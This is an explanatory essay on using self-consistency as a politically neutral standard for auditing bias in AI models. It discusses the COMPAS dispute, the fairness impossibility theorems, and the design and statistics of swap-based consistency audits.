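# Self-consistency as a politically neutral standard for auditing bias in AI models

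## Bias audits, disputed norms and the case for a consistency test

A bias audit of an AI model is a structured test of whether the model favours some people, groups or viewpoints without justification. Auditors can count how often a chatbot argues for one party's position, or how often a hiring tool turns women down, and they will usually agree on the counts. The harder part is deciding whether a gap is justified, which depends on a fairness norm, meaning a substantive rule about which differences in treatment or outcome are acceptable. People who disagree about politics tend to disagree about these norms too. One proposal tries to avoid this disagreement by comparing the model only with itself. Auditors give it two cases that count as equivalent and check that it treats them equally. If that works, people with opposed politics could accept the same audit.

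In July 2025 Andrew Bailey, then attorney general of Missouri, sent demand letters to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta. Someone had asked their chatbots to rank the last five presidents on antisemitism, and ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI had put Donald Trump last. Bailey's office called the answers deeply misleading in a press release, *Attorney General Bailey Fights To Expose Big Tech Censorship Of President Trump*, because Trump had moved the US embassy to Jerusalem and signed the Abraham Accords between Israel and several Arab states. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency, a news service, then put the question to ChatGPT. Its article *Missouri’s top lawyer threatens tech companies after AI chatbots rank Trump low* reports that the answer cited Trump's dinner with the antisemite Nick Fuentes, his use of the slur "shylock" for bankers, and his accusation that Jews who vote for Democrats are disloyal.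 A writer for Reason magazine mocked Bailey for investigating companies over their failure to spread pro-Trump propaganda.

Both sides agree on what the chatbots wrote. Bailey judges a president by policy towards Israel, and by that standard last place is absurd and the answer looks biased. Someone who judges a president by what he says about Jews and whom he dines with would find the same answer reasonable. More data about the chatbots would not settle the disagreement, because it is about which facts should count.

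The wider argument over left-leaning chatbots follows the same pattern. In the Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 Americans evaluated anonymised answers from 24 large language models (the systems behind chatbots) on 30 political topics. Across 180,126 evaluations, Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models favour Democratic views. Hagendorff (2025), in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, accepts that the lean exists but objects to treating it as a defect. He argues that training a model to avoid harm and tell the truth will make it lean left, partly because avoiding harm and including outsiders are progressive priorities, and partly because some false beliefs, such as climate-change denial, are more common on the far right. The word "bias" suggests a departure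 from neutrality, which he thinks is neither feasible nor desirable in such a model. He also describes a conservative who would disagree with him, one who wants a model to honour loyalty, authority and tradition and finds that developers left those values out.

### What an audit compares the model with

Auditing bias is difficult partly because the word is ambiguous. In *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, Danks and London (2017) complained that people use "bias" sometimes as a neutral description and sometimes as a criticism. They prefer the older, neutral sense, in which bias is deviation from a standard, so the same thing can be biased by one standard and unbiased by another. For example, women made up 7.8 percent of the aerospace engineering workforce at the time, which is a statistical bias relative to the population. Whether it is also a moral bias depends on a moral standard and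 on why so few women work in the field. They conclude that anyone who alleges bias has to name the standard.

An audit therefore needs something to hold the model's behaviour up against, and there are roughly four candidates.

The simplest standard for an audit is a true answer. *Problematic Machine Behavior* (2021), a review of 62 algorithm audits, includes one that checked Google's guesses about the age of logged-out users and found success rates of 17 percent for women and 6 percent for men. The auditors could mark each guess right or wrong because each user has a real age. Most political questions have no such answer. Andrew Hall, a Stanford researcher who worked on the survey of 10,007 Americans, argues in Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture* that contested issues have no ground truth, and hence no objectively correct answer to call unbiased.

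Another option is to set a target distribution, deciding in advance what mix of outputs a fair model would produce. A *Washington Post* test comes close to this. In *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, Schaul (2026) had several companies' models answer political questions in 30 words and recorded whether each answer contained a left-leaning argument, a right-leaning one or both. OpenAI's model gave only left-leaning arguments 80 percent of the time, while Google's Gemini gave both sides in more than 90 percent of its answers. These figures are evidence that OpenAI's model is biased and Gemini is fair only if every answer should contain both sides. Gemini gave both sides even when asked whether the United States should conquer new territory for its resources. No other model offered an argument for conquest. Hall told Schaul he was surprised that the other models had not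 caught up with Gemini's balance. Ceren Budak of the University of Michigan replied, in effect, that neutrality is one value among several and that she worries more about harm to vulnerable people.

An auditor can also measure how far a model's views are from those of a reference population. OpenAI's and DeepSeek's models both argued against the death penalty, which most Americans have supported for decades, so both deviate from American opinion on this issue. The auditor still has to explain why American opinion is the right standard for a product people use worldwide, and why a majority view should set the standard for a moral question at all.

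The remaining candidate for a standard is the model's own behaviour in comparable cases. Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026), in *Poli-Bias*, wrote hypothetical scenarios in which one country harms another by violating international law, gave each scenario to a model, then swapped the two countries' names and gave it again. If the model calls an attack a "security operation" when one country carries it out and an "invasion" when the other does, the auditor has found a difference in treatment without having to decide which description is right.

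Comparing results between groups of people differs from a swap test, which presents the same case twice, changes only an identity such as a name, party or country, and compares the two responses. New York City requires employers who use automated hiring tools to commission a bias audit every year. Under the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a guide to the law, the auditor must at least calculate selection or scoring rates by sex and by race or ethnicity, and an impact ratio, which divides one group's rate by that of the highest-scoring group. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.8, but the gap might come from the tool or from differences in the applicants' qualifications. A swap test rules out the second explanation because only the identity changes. The city's law also leaves the fairness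 norm open. Employers must publish the ratio, but the law requires no particular action whatever the ratio is, though other laws against discrimination still apply.

### Self-consistency

For a bias audit, a model is self-consistent if it treats cases that count as equivalent equally. Let f(x) be the model's response to a prompt x. An accuracy test requires a correct answer y to compare with f(x). A consistency test requires a second prompt x′ and judgements about whether x and x′ are equivalent and whether f(x) and f(x′) amount to equal treatment. The model is self-consistent over a set of prompts if every equivalent pair in the set gets equal treatment.

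This definition is attractive because it doesn't contain y, but somebody still has to make the two judgements it does contain. Abboud and colleagues are careful to require a model to apply comparable standards to both versions of a scenario *if* the countries' identities are irrelevant to the analysis the user asked for.

Machine-learning researchers also use "self-consistency" to name a decoding method that samples several answers to one question and keeps the most common. The method doesn't ensure that a model treats matching cases alike. A model using it could still reliably settle on "invasion" for one country and "security operation" for the other. Repeatability doesn't ensure equal treatment either. Schaul put each question to each model five times and found that the share of left- and right-leaning arguments stayed fairly stable, but this doesn't show how the models would handle a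 matching question from the other side.

The test applies the old maxim that like cases should be treated alike. In *Fairness as Equal Concession*, van Nood and Yeomans (2021) call this the standard view of fairness in the literature on AI and trace its philosophical discussion to Book V of Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*. For Aristotle, a fair distribution of honour or wealth is proportional to desert, so equally deserving people get equal shares. Fair correction of an injury instead returns both parties to their original, equal standing. What makes two cases alike therefore depends on what is at stake, and van Nood and Yeomans take this as a reason to doubt that the maxim supplies any independent standard.

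### The case for consistency

The first advantage of a consistency test is that an auditor can use it without knowing the right policy on the death penalty, what the average American thinks of it, or how many sentences each side deserves. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a model to be more consistent without asking people to label anything as left-wing or right-wing.

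An accusation of double standards has force because it does not depend on the accuser's own values. When Phan and colleagues asked GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, to criticise Christianity, it produced a long critique under ten headings, with some caveats at the end. When they asked it to criticise Islam, it declined to make a blanket attack on "Islam or any religion" and offered a narrower critique of particular doctrines, movements and practices. Someone who thinks chatbots should never attack a religion can object to this pair of answers, and so can someone who thinks they should criticise every religion freely. The two want opposite remedies, but they can agree that something has gone wrong without first settling how chatbots should treat religion.

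Both sides of political disputes about AI appeal to the principle of equal treatment, at least in public. Bailey demanded that the four companies explain, among other things, whether they coach their algorithms to treat political viewpoints differently. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, told Schaul that it trains Claude "to treat different political viewpoints equally". Hall reports in Free Systems that Democrats, Republicans and Independents all gave their highest quality ratings to answers that came across as unslanted. This is encouraging for a shared standard, but the evidence is less direct because the survey measured slant in answers rather than unequal treatment of matching requests.

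Phan and colleagues argue that bias belongs to individuals and not necessarily to opinions. In their example, someone who says "I hate cats" need not be biased against cats if they dislike all animals equally. On this view, a model can be blunt or even harsh as long as it treats everyone that way, and auditors don't need to remove its opinions. For the same reason, reading single answers is a poor way to find bias. A model can report that a politician's speech went down well but contained controversial claims, or that it contained controversial claims but went down well. Both sentences are defensible and state the same facts, but they leave different impressions. Only a comparison across many politicians would show whether one party usually gets the more favorable ordering.

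The "I hate cats" example works because it compares cats with other animals. If the same person is asked whether the town should fund an animal shelter or a library, their equal dislike of all animals biases them toward the library. Whether someone is consistent therefore depends on which cases the tester compares.

### Three claims that need separate tests

People who recommend consistency as a standard for bias audits may have any of three claims in mind, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

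1. Necessity: every unbiased model is self-consistent, so a model that fails a sound consistency test is biased. A counterexample would be a model that treats equivalent cases differently and is fair all the same, perhaps because the difference is chance variation, or because it makes up for an earlier disadvantage.
2. Sufficiency: every self-consistent model is unbiased, so a model that passes has nothing more to answer for on this score. The obvious threat is a model that applies one false belief, or one ugly value, to everybody alike.
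3. Neutrality: an auditor can run the test without adopting any side's fairness norm. This fails if choosing the equivalent cases, or deciding that two responses are equal, already requires such a norm.

Phan and colleagues come close to treating inconsistency as both necessary and sufficient for bias, since they describe bias as inconsistent writing that systematically favours a particular side. Because the favouring must be systematic, a model that is inconsistent at random is not biased, and a single failed pair is only weak evidence of bias.

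Sufficiency is the more ambitious of those two claims because it depends on a view of what fairness is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* separates comparative complaints, about being worse off than someone in a similar position, from non-comparative ones, about getting less than one's due regardless of what others get. A consistency test can register only comparative complaints. If a model misinforms every user equally, no user is treated worse than another, but each still has a grievance. Some philosophers would call that grievance unfairness, and others would classify it differently, for example as a matter of justice. Anyone who defends sufficiency has to argue that the grievance, whatever it is called, is not a matter of bias.

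Neutrality is the claim with the most political weight, because Trump has signed an executive order calling for AI models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools". Neutrality is also logically independent of the other two claims. A perfectly neutral test could still miss most of what matters, and it could be impossible to set up a test that catches everything that matters without taking sides.

The Missouri ranking shows how the claims differ. Suppose ChatGPT judged all five presidents by their remarks and their company, with the same rigour for each, and Trump still came last. If sufficiency holds, the ranking is unbiased and Bailey's complaint fails. He would presumably answer that remarks and company are the wrong things to measure, but that is an objection to the norm, which no comparison between presidents can address. An auditor would also have to decide which episode in another presidency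 is equivalent to Trump's dinner with Nick Fuentes before certifying that the rigour was the same.

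## Why common fairness criteria cannot all be met

A tool that predicts what people will do usually cannot satisfy all the plausible fairness norms at once, so auditors have to choose between them. The proof takes a few lines of algebra. Researchers found it while trying to understand a dispute about a tool that American courts use to judge how likely defendants are to reoffend.

### The COMPAS dispute

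The tool, COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), scores defendants from 1 to 10 using 137 items drawn from their own answers and from criminal records. Race is not one of the items. Judges see the scores when they decide on bail, sentencing or parole.

In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that the risk-assessment tool COMPAS was biased against Black defendants in Broward County, Florida. Among people whom police did not arrest again within two years, Black defendants were 1.9 times as likely as white defendants to have been labelled high-risk (Green 2022, *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*). Among those who did reoffend, white defendants were more likely than Black defendants to have been labelled low-risk. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that ProPublica had chosen the wrong measure. It mainly argued that a Black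 defendant and a white defendant with the same score were equally likely to reoffend (Hellman 2020, *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*).

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, analysed ProPublica's data on 6,150 Black and white defendants and found that both sides' numbers were roughly right. A high-risk label was about equally reliable for the two groups, but the error rates differed. Some critics had objected that ProPublica set the threshold for "high risk" too low, at scores above 4, but the gap remained at a threshold of 7. Differences in criminal history explain only part of the gap. Among people who did not reoffend, the odds of a high-risk label were 2.6 times higher for Black defendants, and still 1.72 times higher after Chouldechova adjusted for age, sex, number of prior offences and seriousness of the charge.

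### The criteria

Suppose a tool labels each person high risk or low risk, and we later find out who reoffends. The two sides in the COMPAS dispute, and the researchers who followed them, used these measures:

- The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of people who do not reoffend that the tool labelled high risk.
- The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of people who do reoffend that the tool labelled low risk.
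- The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of people with a high-risk label who do reoffend.
- Calibration applies to scores instead of labels. If scores are probabilities, a tool is calibrated within groups when, for example, 70 percent of the people in each group who score 0.7 go on to reoffend.
- Selection parity holds when the tool gives the high-risk label to the same share of each group, whatever the people in it go on to do.

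A group fairness criterion requires a statistic, such as the false positive rate, to be equal across groups. ProPublica objected that the false positive and false negative rates were unequal, and Northpointe responded that the positive predictive values were equal.

Selection parity played little part in the COMPAS dispute, but it matters a lot in hiring, where New York's impact ratio measures how far a tool departs from it. Many practitioners treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of discrimination, a test known in the US as the four-fifths rule. *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* argues that the law contains no such rule for establishing discrimination, and that the test flags some harmless practices and misses some that deserve scrutiny. Chouldechova finds selection parity hard to justify for predictions of reoffending. If one group reoffends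 more than another, even a perfectly accurate tool would violate selection parity.

The maxim that like cases should be treated alike is compatible with more than one fairness measure. Green explains that equal error rates are based on the idea that people who behave alike should get similar treatment, so two people who both stay out of trouble should have the same chance of a low-risk label. Equal PPV and calibration are based on the idea that people who are equally likely to reoffend should get similar treatment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point about COMPAS, whose critics and defenders could both appeal to the maxim.

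### Why the error rates come apart

Chouldechova's central result is an identity that links PPV and the two error rates to the base rate p, the share of a group that reoffends:

FPR = p/(1−p) · (1−PPV)/PPV · (1−FNR)

The derivation starts with a group of N people, of whom pN reoffend. The tool correctly labels pN(1−FNR) of those who reoffend as high risk. These true positives are a fraction PPV of everyone with that label, and false positives are the remaining 1−PPV. So there are (1−PPV)/PPV false positives for every true positive, or pN(1−FNR)·(1−PPV)/PPV in total. Dividing this total by the (1−p)N people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate.

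Suppose a tool has a PPV of 80 percent and an FNR of 20 percent in each of two groups of 1,000 people, one with a base rate of 50 percent and the other with a base rate of 20 percent.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| … with a high-risk label | 400 | 160 |
| … with a low-risk label | 100 | 40 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| … with a high-risk label | 100 | 40 |
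| … with a low-risk label | 400 | 760 |
| PPV | 400/500 = 80% | 160/200 = 80% |
| FNR | 100/500 = 20% | 40/200 = 20% |
| FPR | 100/500 = 20% | 40/800 = 5% |

A law-abiding member of group A is four times as likely to be labeled high-risk as a law-abiding member of group B, although nobody designed the tool to be harsher on group A. In both groups, the tool catches the same share of reoffenders, and a fifth of its high-risk labels are mistakes. But group A has more reoffenders, so it gets more high-risk labels and therefore more mistaken ones. It also has fewer law-abiding people, so a larger share of them are mislabeled.

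The base rates in the Broward County data were 51 percent for Black defendants and 39 percent for white defendants. At these base rates, a tool with the same positive predictive value and false negative rate for both groups would have a false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. The actual gap was larger because COMPAS also had a lower false negative rate for Black defendants.

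A designer can choose which statistic to leave unequal. In the example, the designer could keep PPV at 80 percent and lower group A's false positive rate to 5 percent. Under the identity, group A's false negative rate would then be 80 percent, so the tool would miss 400 of the group's 500 reoffenders. Chouldechova found a milder version of this problem in the COMPAS data, where matching the white false positive rate at equal PPV would raise the false negative rate for Black defendants to about 70 percent. The designer could instead equalise both error rates and give up equal PPV, which she thinks may be preferable in some cases. If both error rates are 20 percent in both groups, the high-risk label in group B goes to 160 people who reoffend and 160 who do not. A judge who sees the label should then be 80 percent confident that someone from group A will reoffend, but only 50 percent confident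 for someone from group B.

### The theorem for scores

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for tools that give each person a probability. The first of its three conditions is calibration within groups. The second is that people who do not reoffend have the same average score in both groups, and the third is the same requirement for people who do reoffend. A tool can meet all three only if the groups have equal base rates or the tool predicts perfectly.

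To prove this, let x be the average score of people who do not reoffend and y the average score of people who do. By the second and third conditions, x and y are the same in both groups. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate p, so in each group (1−p)x + py = p, which rearranges to x = p/(1−p) · (1−y). With a base rate of 50 percent this gives x = 1−y, and with a base rate of 20 percent it gives x = (1−y)/4. Both equations can hold only if y = 1 and x = 0, so everyone who reoffends must have a score of 1 and everyone else a score of 0. If the base rates are equal, the two equations are the same and imperfect tools can satisfy them. For example, a tool that gives everyone the base rate as a score would satisfy them, although it could not tell people apart.

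Kleinberg and colleagues showed that even coming close to meeting all three conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect predictions. The theorem holds regardless of how the scores are produced, so it applies to human judges as much as to software.

Whether fairness criteria conflict depends on exactly which ones an auditor combines. *Calibration by group, error rate parity, sufficiency, and separation* (2022) points out that a calibrated tool can still have equal error rates at a particular cutoff. In the two-group example, suppose that everyone labelled high risk scores 0.8 in group A and 0.5 in group B. These scores match the true rates of reoffending, and the low-risk people in each group could also have accurate scores. The tool is then calibrated, and its error rates are all 20 percent in both groups, but its "high risk" label covers two different levels of risk. The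 binary version of the conflict also has an exception. A tool that never wrongly labels anyone high risk has a PPV of 100 percent and an FPR of zero in every group, and it can still miss the same share of reoffenders in each. Its low-risk label would nonetheless mean different things in the two groups. Nielsen and Stewart (2024), in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, proposed a weakened form of calibration, called Spanning, that is compatible with equal error rates outside trivial cases. Results like these leave some room for compromise, but a designer who compromises still gives up part of what calibration or equal PPV offered.

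### Better data and better models

Replacing a crude tool like COMPAS with a more capable model trained on the same facts would not remove the conflict. Kleinberg and colleagues already assume that the tool has the true probability of reoffending for every combination of facts in its data, and more computing power or training cannot improve on that. Better training can even make a model less fair by some criteria. Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt, in *The Implicit Fairness Criterion of Unconstrained Learning*, prove that as a learned score gets closer to the best achievable one, it violates equal error rates and selection parity more strongly. Ordinary training moves a model towards calibration, which takes it further from the other two criteria when base rates differ.

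New kinds of information can narrow the gap in false positive rates by making predictions more accurate. If the tool in the example had a PPV of 95 percent in both groups and still missed 20 percent of reoffenders, the false positive rates would be about 4 percent and 1 percent. The gap would shrink from 15 percentage points to about 3, although a law-abiding member of group A would still be four times as likely to get the wrong label. Closing the gap would require knowing in advance who will reoffend, and reoffending depends partly on things that have not happened yet.

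Better data could also change the base rates. COMPAS data record arrests, and many crimes never lead to one. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police cleared 46 percent of violent crimes and 19.4 percent of property crimes. If police are more likely to catch Black reoffenders than white ones, the measured difference in base rates is partly an artefact of policing. Hellman recalls a 1976 Supreme Court case in which Oklahoma defended a higher drinking age for men by citing their arrests for drunk driving. Justice Brennan suspected that police arrested reckless young men but escorted reckless young women home. If such distortions accounted for the whole difference between two groups, accurate data would show equal base rates, and the exception for equal base rates would apply. Green argues that they do not account for all of it in American criminal justice, because discrimination has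 also created conditions that lead to more crime in Black communities.

### Which criterion matters

If no tool can satisfy every criterion, perhaps some of them are not requirements of fairness. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, defends this view with a thought experiment. Each person gets a random coin, labeled with its true chance of landing heads, and goes at random into one of two rooms. An algorithm reads each label, reports the number as that person's score, and predicts heads if it is above 0.5. It does not use the room assignments, and no algorithm could be expected to predict better. Hedden considers it perfectly fair.

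Suppose room A has 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and 8 with coins labelled 0.125, while room B has 10 people with coins labelled 0.6 and 10 with coins labelled 0.4. If the coins land exactly as their labels predict, 10 of the 20 people in each room get heads. The base rates are equal, but the algorithm's statistics differ:

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| FPR | 3/10 | 4/10 |
| FNR | 1/10 | 4/10 |
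| PPV | 9/12 | 6/10 |
| Share predicted heads | 12/20 | 10/20 |

The algorithm makes more mistakes in room B because the coins there are closer to even and so harder to predict. It violates ten of the eleven statistical criteria Hedden considers, meeting only calibration within groups. The ten include equal PPV and equal error rates, so the case is a problem for Northpointe's preferred measure as well as ProPublica's.

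One fair algorithm that violates a criterion is enough to show that fairness does not require it, and Hedden's coin case provides a good example. The case gives less support to calibration, because the algorithm satisfies calibration by using the true chances as its scores, and one fair algorithm satisfying a criterion does not show that fairness requires it. Hedden therefore argues separately that if a score of 0.7 corresponds to different probabilities for different groups, the tool treats people differently because of their group. He adds that calibration is probably not sufficient for fairness, and that a violation of the other criteria can still be evidence of bias.

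Critics doubt that Hedden's coin example tells us much about people. *People are not coins* (Hertweck, 2023) argues that morally different types of prediction call for different fairness constraints. Hedden concedes that his rooms have no history of oppression and do not influence how the coins land, whereas race affects both how people live and what a tool can observe about them. Another objection, which the Stanford Encyclopedia attributes to Hu, is that everyone belongs to many groups at once. A score can mean the same thing for Black and white defendants, and the same thing for men and women, but still mean something different for Black women. Only a perfect predictor would be calibrated for every group a person belongs to.

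Calibration can also require a tool to use group membership. Hedden imagines unlabeled coins, about which we know only that every coin in room A has a 10 percent chance of heads and every coin in room B has a 30 percent chance. A tool can give calibrated scores that match these chances only by using which room a coin is in. If fairness cannot require both calibration and ignoring the group, Hedden would rather drop the requirement to ignore the group. Someone who thinks fairness means ignoring race would drop calibration instead.

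Hellman thinks that calibration and equal PPV concern what a judge should believe about a defendant, while fairness usually concerns what the judge does. That decision also depends on how harmful a mistake would be, so a judge who knows only how reliable a risk score is can't yet decide how to act on it. In one of her examples, a doctor thinks it very unlikely that a baby has rabies after a bat gets into the house, but recommends shots because untreated rabies is fatal. In another, a juror is 75 percent sure that a man punched someone, which is enough to find him liable in a civil case but not to convict him of a crime.

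In the earlier example, if a high-risk label adds 12 months in jail, people who would not have reoffended serve an average of 2.4 extra months in group A and 0.6 in group B, even though the label is equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova proves that, in general, the difference between these averages equals the difference in false positive rates multiplied by the size of the penalty.

Even so, Hellman does not require equal error rates. She looks at the ratio of false positives to false negatives, because a court that gives more weight to avoiding wrongful detention for one group than for another is treating them unequally. In the example the ratio is 1 in group A and 0.25 in group B, which could suggest that the tool's designers cared less about wrongly labelling members of group A, but the different base rates produce the whole difference. She therefore regards unequal ratios as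 a reason to suspect unfairness, for instance from biased data or from a tool that compounds an earlier injustice, and not as unfair in themselves. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Long argues for different risk thresholds when mistakes harm one group more, while Lazar and Stone call a model unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its designers could improve it without unreasonable losses to everyone else.

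Lippert-Rasmussen (2024), in *Algorithmic and Non-Algorithmic Fairness*, uses an example from ordinary hiring to test whether fairness requires calibration. More men than women are qualified for a job because of past sexist discrimination. An employer's judgement that an applicant is qualified is therefore more likely to be correct when the applicant is a man, so the process is not calibrated. Most people would not think fairness requires the employer to correct this, which could mean marking women down relative to men with the same assessment. If fairness does not require calibration in hiring, and there is no relevant difference between hiring and sentencing, it does not require calibration in sentencing either. Lippert-Rasmussen is confident that the same standard should apply to algorithms and to ordinary decisions, but less sure which of these claims to give up if they conflict. He does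 not endorse equal error rates as an alternative, and allows that perhaps neither criterion defines fairness.

### Whether the framing creates the conflict

Green argues that the search for the right criterion starts too late, because by the time a judge sees a risk score, social conditions have already made one group more likely to reoffend and the law already prescribes jail for high-risk people. He calls an approach that considers only the decision itself "formal algorithmic fairness". He proposes "substantive algorithmic fairness" instead, which also takes into account what caused the difference between the groups and what happens to people rated high-risk.

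A tool that predicted reoffending perfectly would satisfy calibration and make no errors for any group, but it would still send a larger share of Black defendants to jail before trial if a larger share of them were going to reoffend. Green considers this unjust because it punishes communities for conditions that others imposed on them. He proposes reducing the difference in risk, for example through better access to education and housing, and reducing the harm of a high score, for example by offering support instead of detention. The first remedy brings base rates closer together, and the second makes it less important which criterion a tool violates.

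Green's argument does not refute the theorems, and he accepts that no one can satisfy every criterion when making decisions about individuals in an unequal society. A judge deciding on bail, for example, cannot wait for reforms such as better schools to reduce that inequality. The argument does show that a tool can satisfy the criteria and still do harm. But it depends on a view about which inequalities are unjust, so an auditor who adopted it would be taking a side in a political dispute.

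Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, also doubts that statistics can settle such disputes. He points out that even if a tool had no racial gap, the question of whether the state should jail people for crimes they have not yet committed would remain. He treats fairness metrics as diagnostics that can help detect discrimination, and thinks that deciding how strongly to correct for it inevitably depends on values.

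### What the theorems cover

The impossibility results apply when a system sorts or scores people and the result can be checked against a fact. The fact may be about the future, such as whether someone reoffends or repays a loan, or about the present, such as whether someone has a disease. The results apply to a language model that screens job applicants if the employer can later see who does the job well. They also apply to a chatbot that refuses requests for hateful material, provided people agree on which requests are hateful. If such requests are more common from one political side, the chatbot cannot in general have equal error rates and equally reliable refusals for both sides. In practice the two sides may disagree about what counts as hateful, and then they will also disagree about the base rates.

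Much of what chatbots produce has no such fact to check it against. Hedden excludes Google Translate from his discussion for this reason. When it translated gender-neutral pronouns as "he" near "doctor" and "she" near "nurse", it may have reinforced a stereotype, but it was not making a prediction about anyone. Essays on gun control are not predictions either. If a user asks for the case for stricter laws and then for the case against them, one essay may be thorough and the other cursory. Neither is a false positive or a false negative, because no later event will show that the model should have argued the other way. An auditor could check the essays for factual mistakes, but error rates and calibration do not apply to their arguments.

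## How a consistency audit works

An auditor who cannot mark the two gun-control essays right or wrong can still compare them with each other. A consistency audit does this for hundreds of pairs of prompts. The auditor chooses the prompts, writes a supposedly equivalent version of each, collects the model's responses to both versions and scores how much they differ. Responses also differ by chance, so the auditor measures how often that happens and subtracts that from the scores. Averaging the results over all pairs gives a rate of unequal treatment. Finally, the auditor checks whether the unequal pairs tend to favour one side.

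### The general form

Let M(x) be the model's response to a prompt x (the earlier definition of self-consistency called it f(x)). Let t be a transformation that turns x into its supposed equivalent, and let d measure the distance between two responses. The model is consistent if

d(M(x), M(t(x))) ≤ ε

for every prompt x in the test and every permitted transformation t, where ε is a small tolerance. The auditor's two judgements are now the choice of permitted transformations (the equivalence judgement) and the choice of d and ε.

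A word-for-word comparison would be a poor choice of d. Good advice to a male patient and to a female patient may differ in every pronoun and still be the same advice. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, therefore compare what they call task-relevant behaviour: a response's conclusions, recommendations, assumptions, supporting information and tone. Chatbots can also answer the same prompt differently each time, so the condition has to be about probabilities. If H(Y) is the behaviour in a response Y, and x′ is the transformed prompt, they require

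P(H(Y) = h | x) ≈ P(H(Y) = h | x′)

for every behaviour h. Suppose a model recommends a specialist to 30 percent of men and 30 percent of women who describe the same symptoms. It meets the condition, although a man and a woman who each asked once would get different recommendations 42 percent of the time.

Nobody has a general formula for H, so auditors usually substitute a model judge, a language model that scores the responses. Demir and colleagues used a reward model, which developers train on human preferences to rate answers, and found that it was itself biased. It gave the same response a higher score when the prompt mentioned a white or male person. To correct for this, they rated both answers under the same prompt, so that any remaining gap in scores came from the answers. They took the answer to the man's question, changed "he" to "she" where necessary, and rated it as an answer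 to the woman's question, alongside the answer she actually got.

### Rewordings, identity swaps and mirrored pairs

The mildest transformation is rewording, which changes a prompt's phrasing and is meant to preserve its meaning. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes a test of whether Claude searches the web when people ask about the US midterms, using more than 200 questions with three variations each. One version asks who is running, and another asks which candidates have officially filed. Even this rewording changes the meaning slightly, because a politician can announce a campaign before filing the papers.

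A swap test changes the identity in a prompt, such as by exchanging the two countries in Poli-Bias. This change is called an identity swap. The wording is easy to control, but the identity sometimes matters to the answer. For example, a doctor should ask a young woman with abdominal pain, but not a young man, whether she might be pregnant. Demir and colleagues built about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ only in race or gender, and labelled each pair by whether the difference affects what a correct response requires. They train the model to respond consistently only to the pairs where the difference has no such effect.

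The two prompts in a mirrored pair are about opposing political positions or figures that supposedly play corresponding roles. In an example from Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), one prompt is about Democratic healthcare policy and the other is about Republican healthcare policy. Because the policies differ, as do the arguments and evidence for them, an honest writer might produce a stronger essay for one than for the other.

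| Transformation | What changes | Innocent explanations for different responses |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording | The phrasing | Chance, or a small shift in meaning |
| Identity swap | A name, party, country or group | Chance, or an identity that matters to the answer |
| Mirrored pair | The position or figure under discussion | Chance, or better evidence on one side |

Mirrored pairs most closely resemble the cases people argue about when they call a chatbot politically biased, but a failed pair is harder to interpret than a failed swap.

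### The noise floor

With all three transformations, responses can differ by chance, and an auditor can measure by how much. The noise floor is the amount by which responses differ even when nothing relevant or political has changed. It comes from randomness in the model and error by the judge. Sending the same prompt twice captures both. A reworded control also captures the model's sensitivity to phrasing, which makes it the better comparison when the test prompts differ by more than a word or two.

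The controls should cover the same topics as the test. Stanford HAI's *Can AI Hold Consistent Values?* (2024) describes a study in which Jared Moore and colleagues asked the language models of the time 8,000 questions on 300 topics, rewording some and translating others into Chinese, German and Japanese. The models were fairly consistent overall, sometimes more so than human participants, but less consistent about euthanasia than about Thanksgiving. An auditor who tested for bias on abortion but used questions about Thanksgiving as controls would mistake some of this ordinary inconsistency for political bias.

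Suppose an auditor runs 200 identity swaps between the two American parties and 200 reworded controls on the same topics. The judge scores 36 of the swapped pairs (18 percent) and 22 of the controls (11 percent) as unequal. The excess is 7 percentage points. If the two sets are independent samples, its standard error is

√(0.18 × 0.82/200 + 0.11 × 0.89/200) ≈ 0.035,

or 3.5 points. The 95 percent confidence interval is 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, so it runs from 0.1 to 13.9 points.

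Most of the 18 percent is therefore noise, and the evidence that swapping the party makes any difference is weak. If the judge had rated one of the unequal swapped pairs as equal, the interval would run from −0.3 to 13.3, which includes zero. Halving the interval's width would take about four times as many pairs. An auditor who reported only that the model "treated the parties unequally in 18 percent of cases" would give readers a much worse impression of the model than the data support.

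### Erratic behaviour and directional bias

The auditor also can't tell from the excess which party benefits. Suppose the Democratic version got the better response in 27 of the 36 unequal pairs and the Republican version in the other 9. If each version were equally likely to get the better response in each of these pairs, a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would happen about 0.4 percent of the time. Across all 200 pairs, the net lean is (27 − 9)/200, or 9 percentage points towards the Democrats, with a confidence interval of roughly 3 to 15 points. This is much stronger evidence of bias than the excess, although both come from the same responses.

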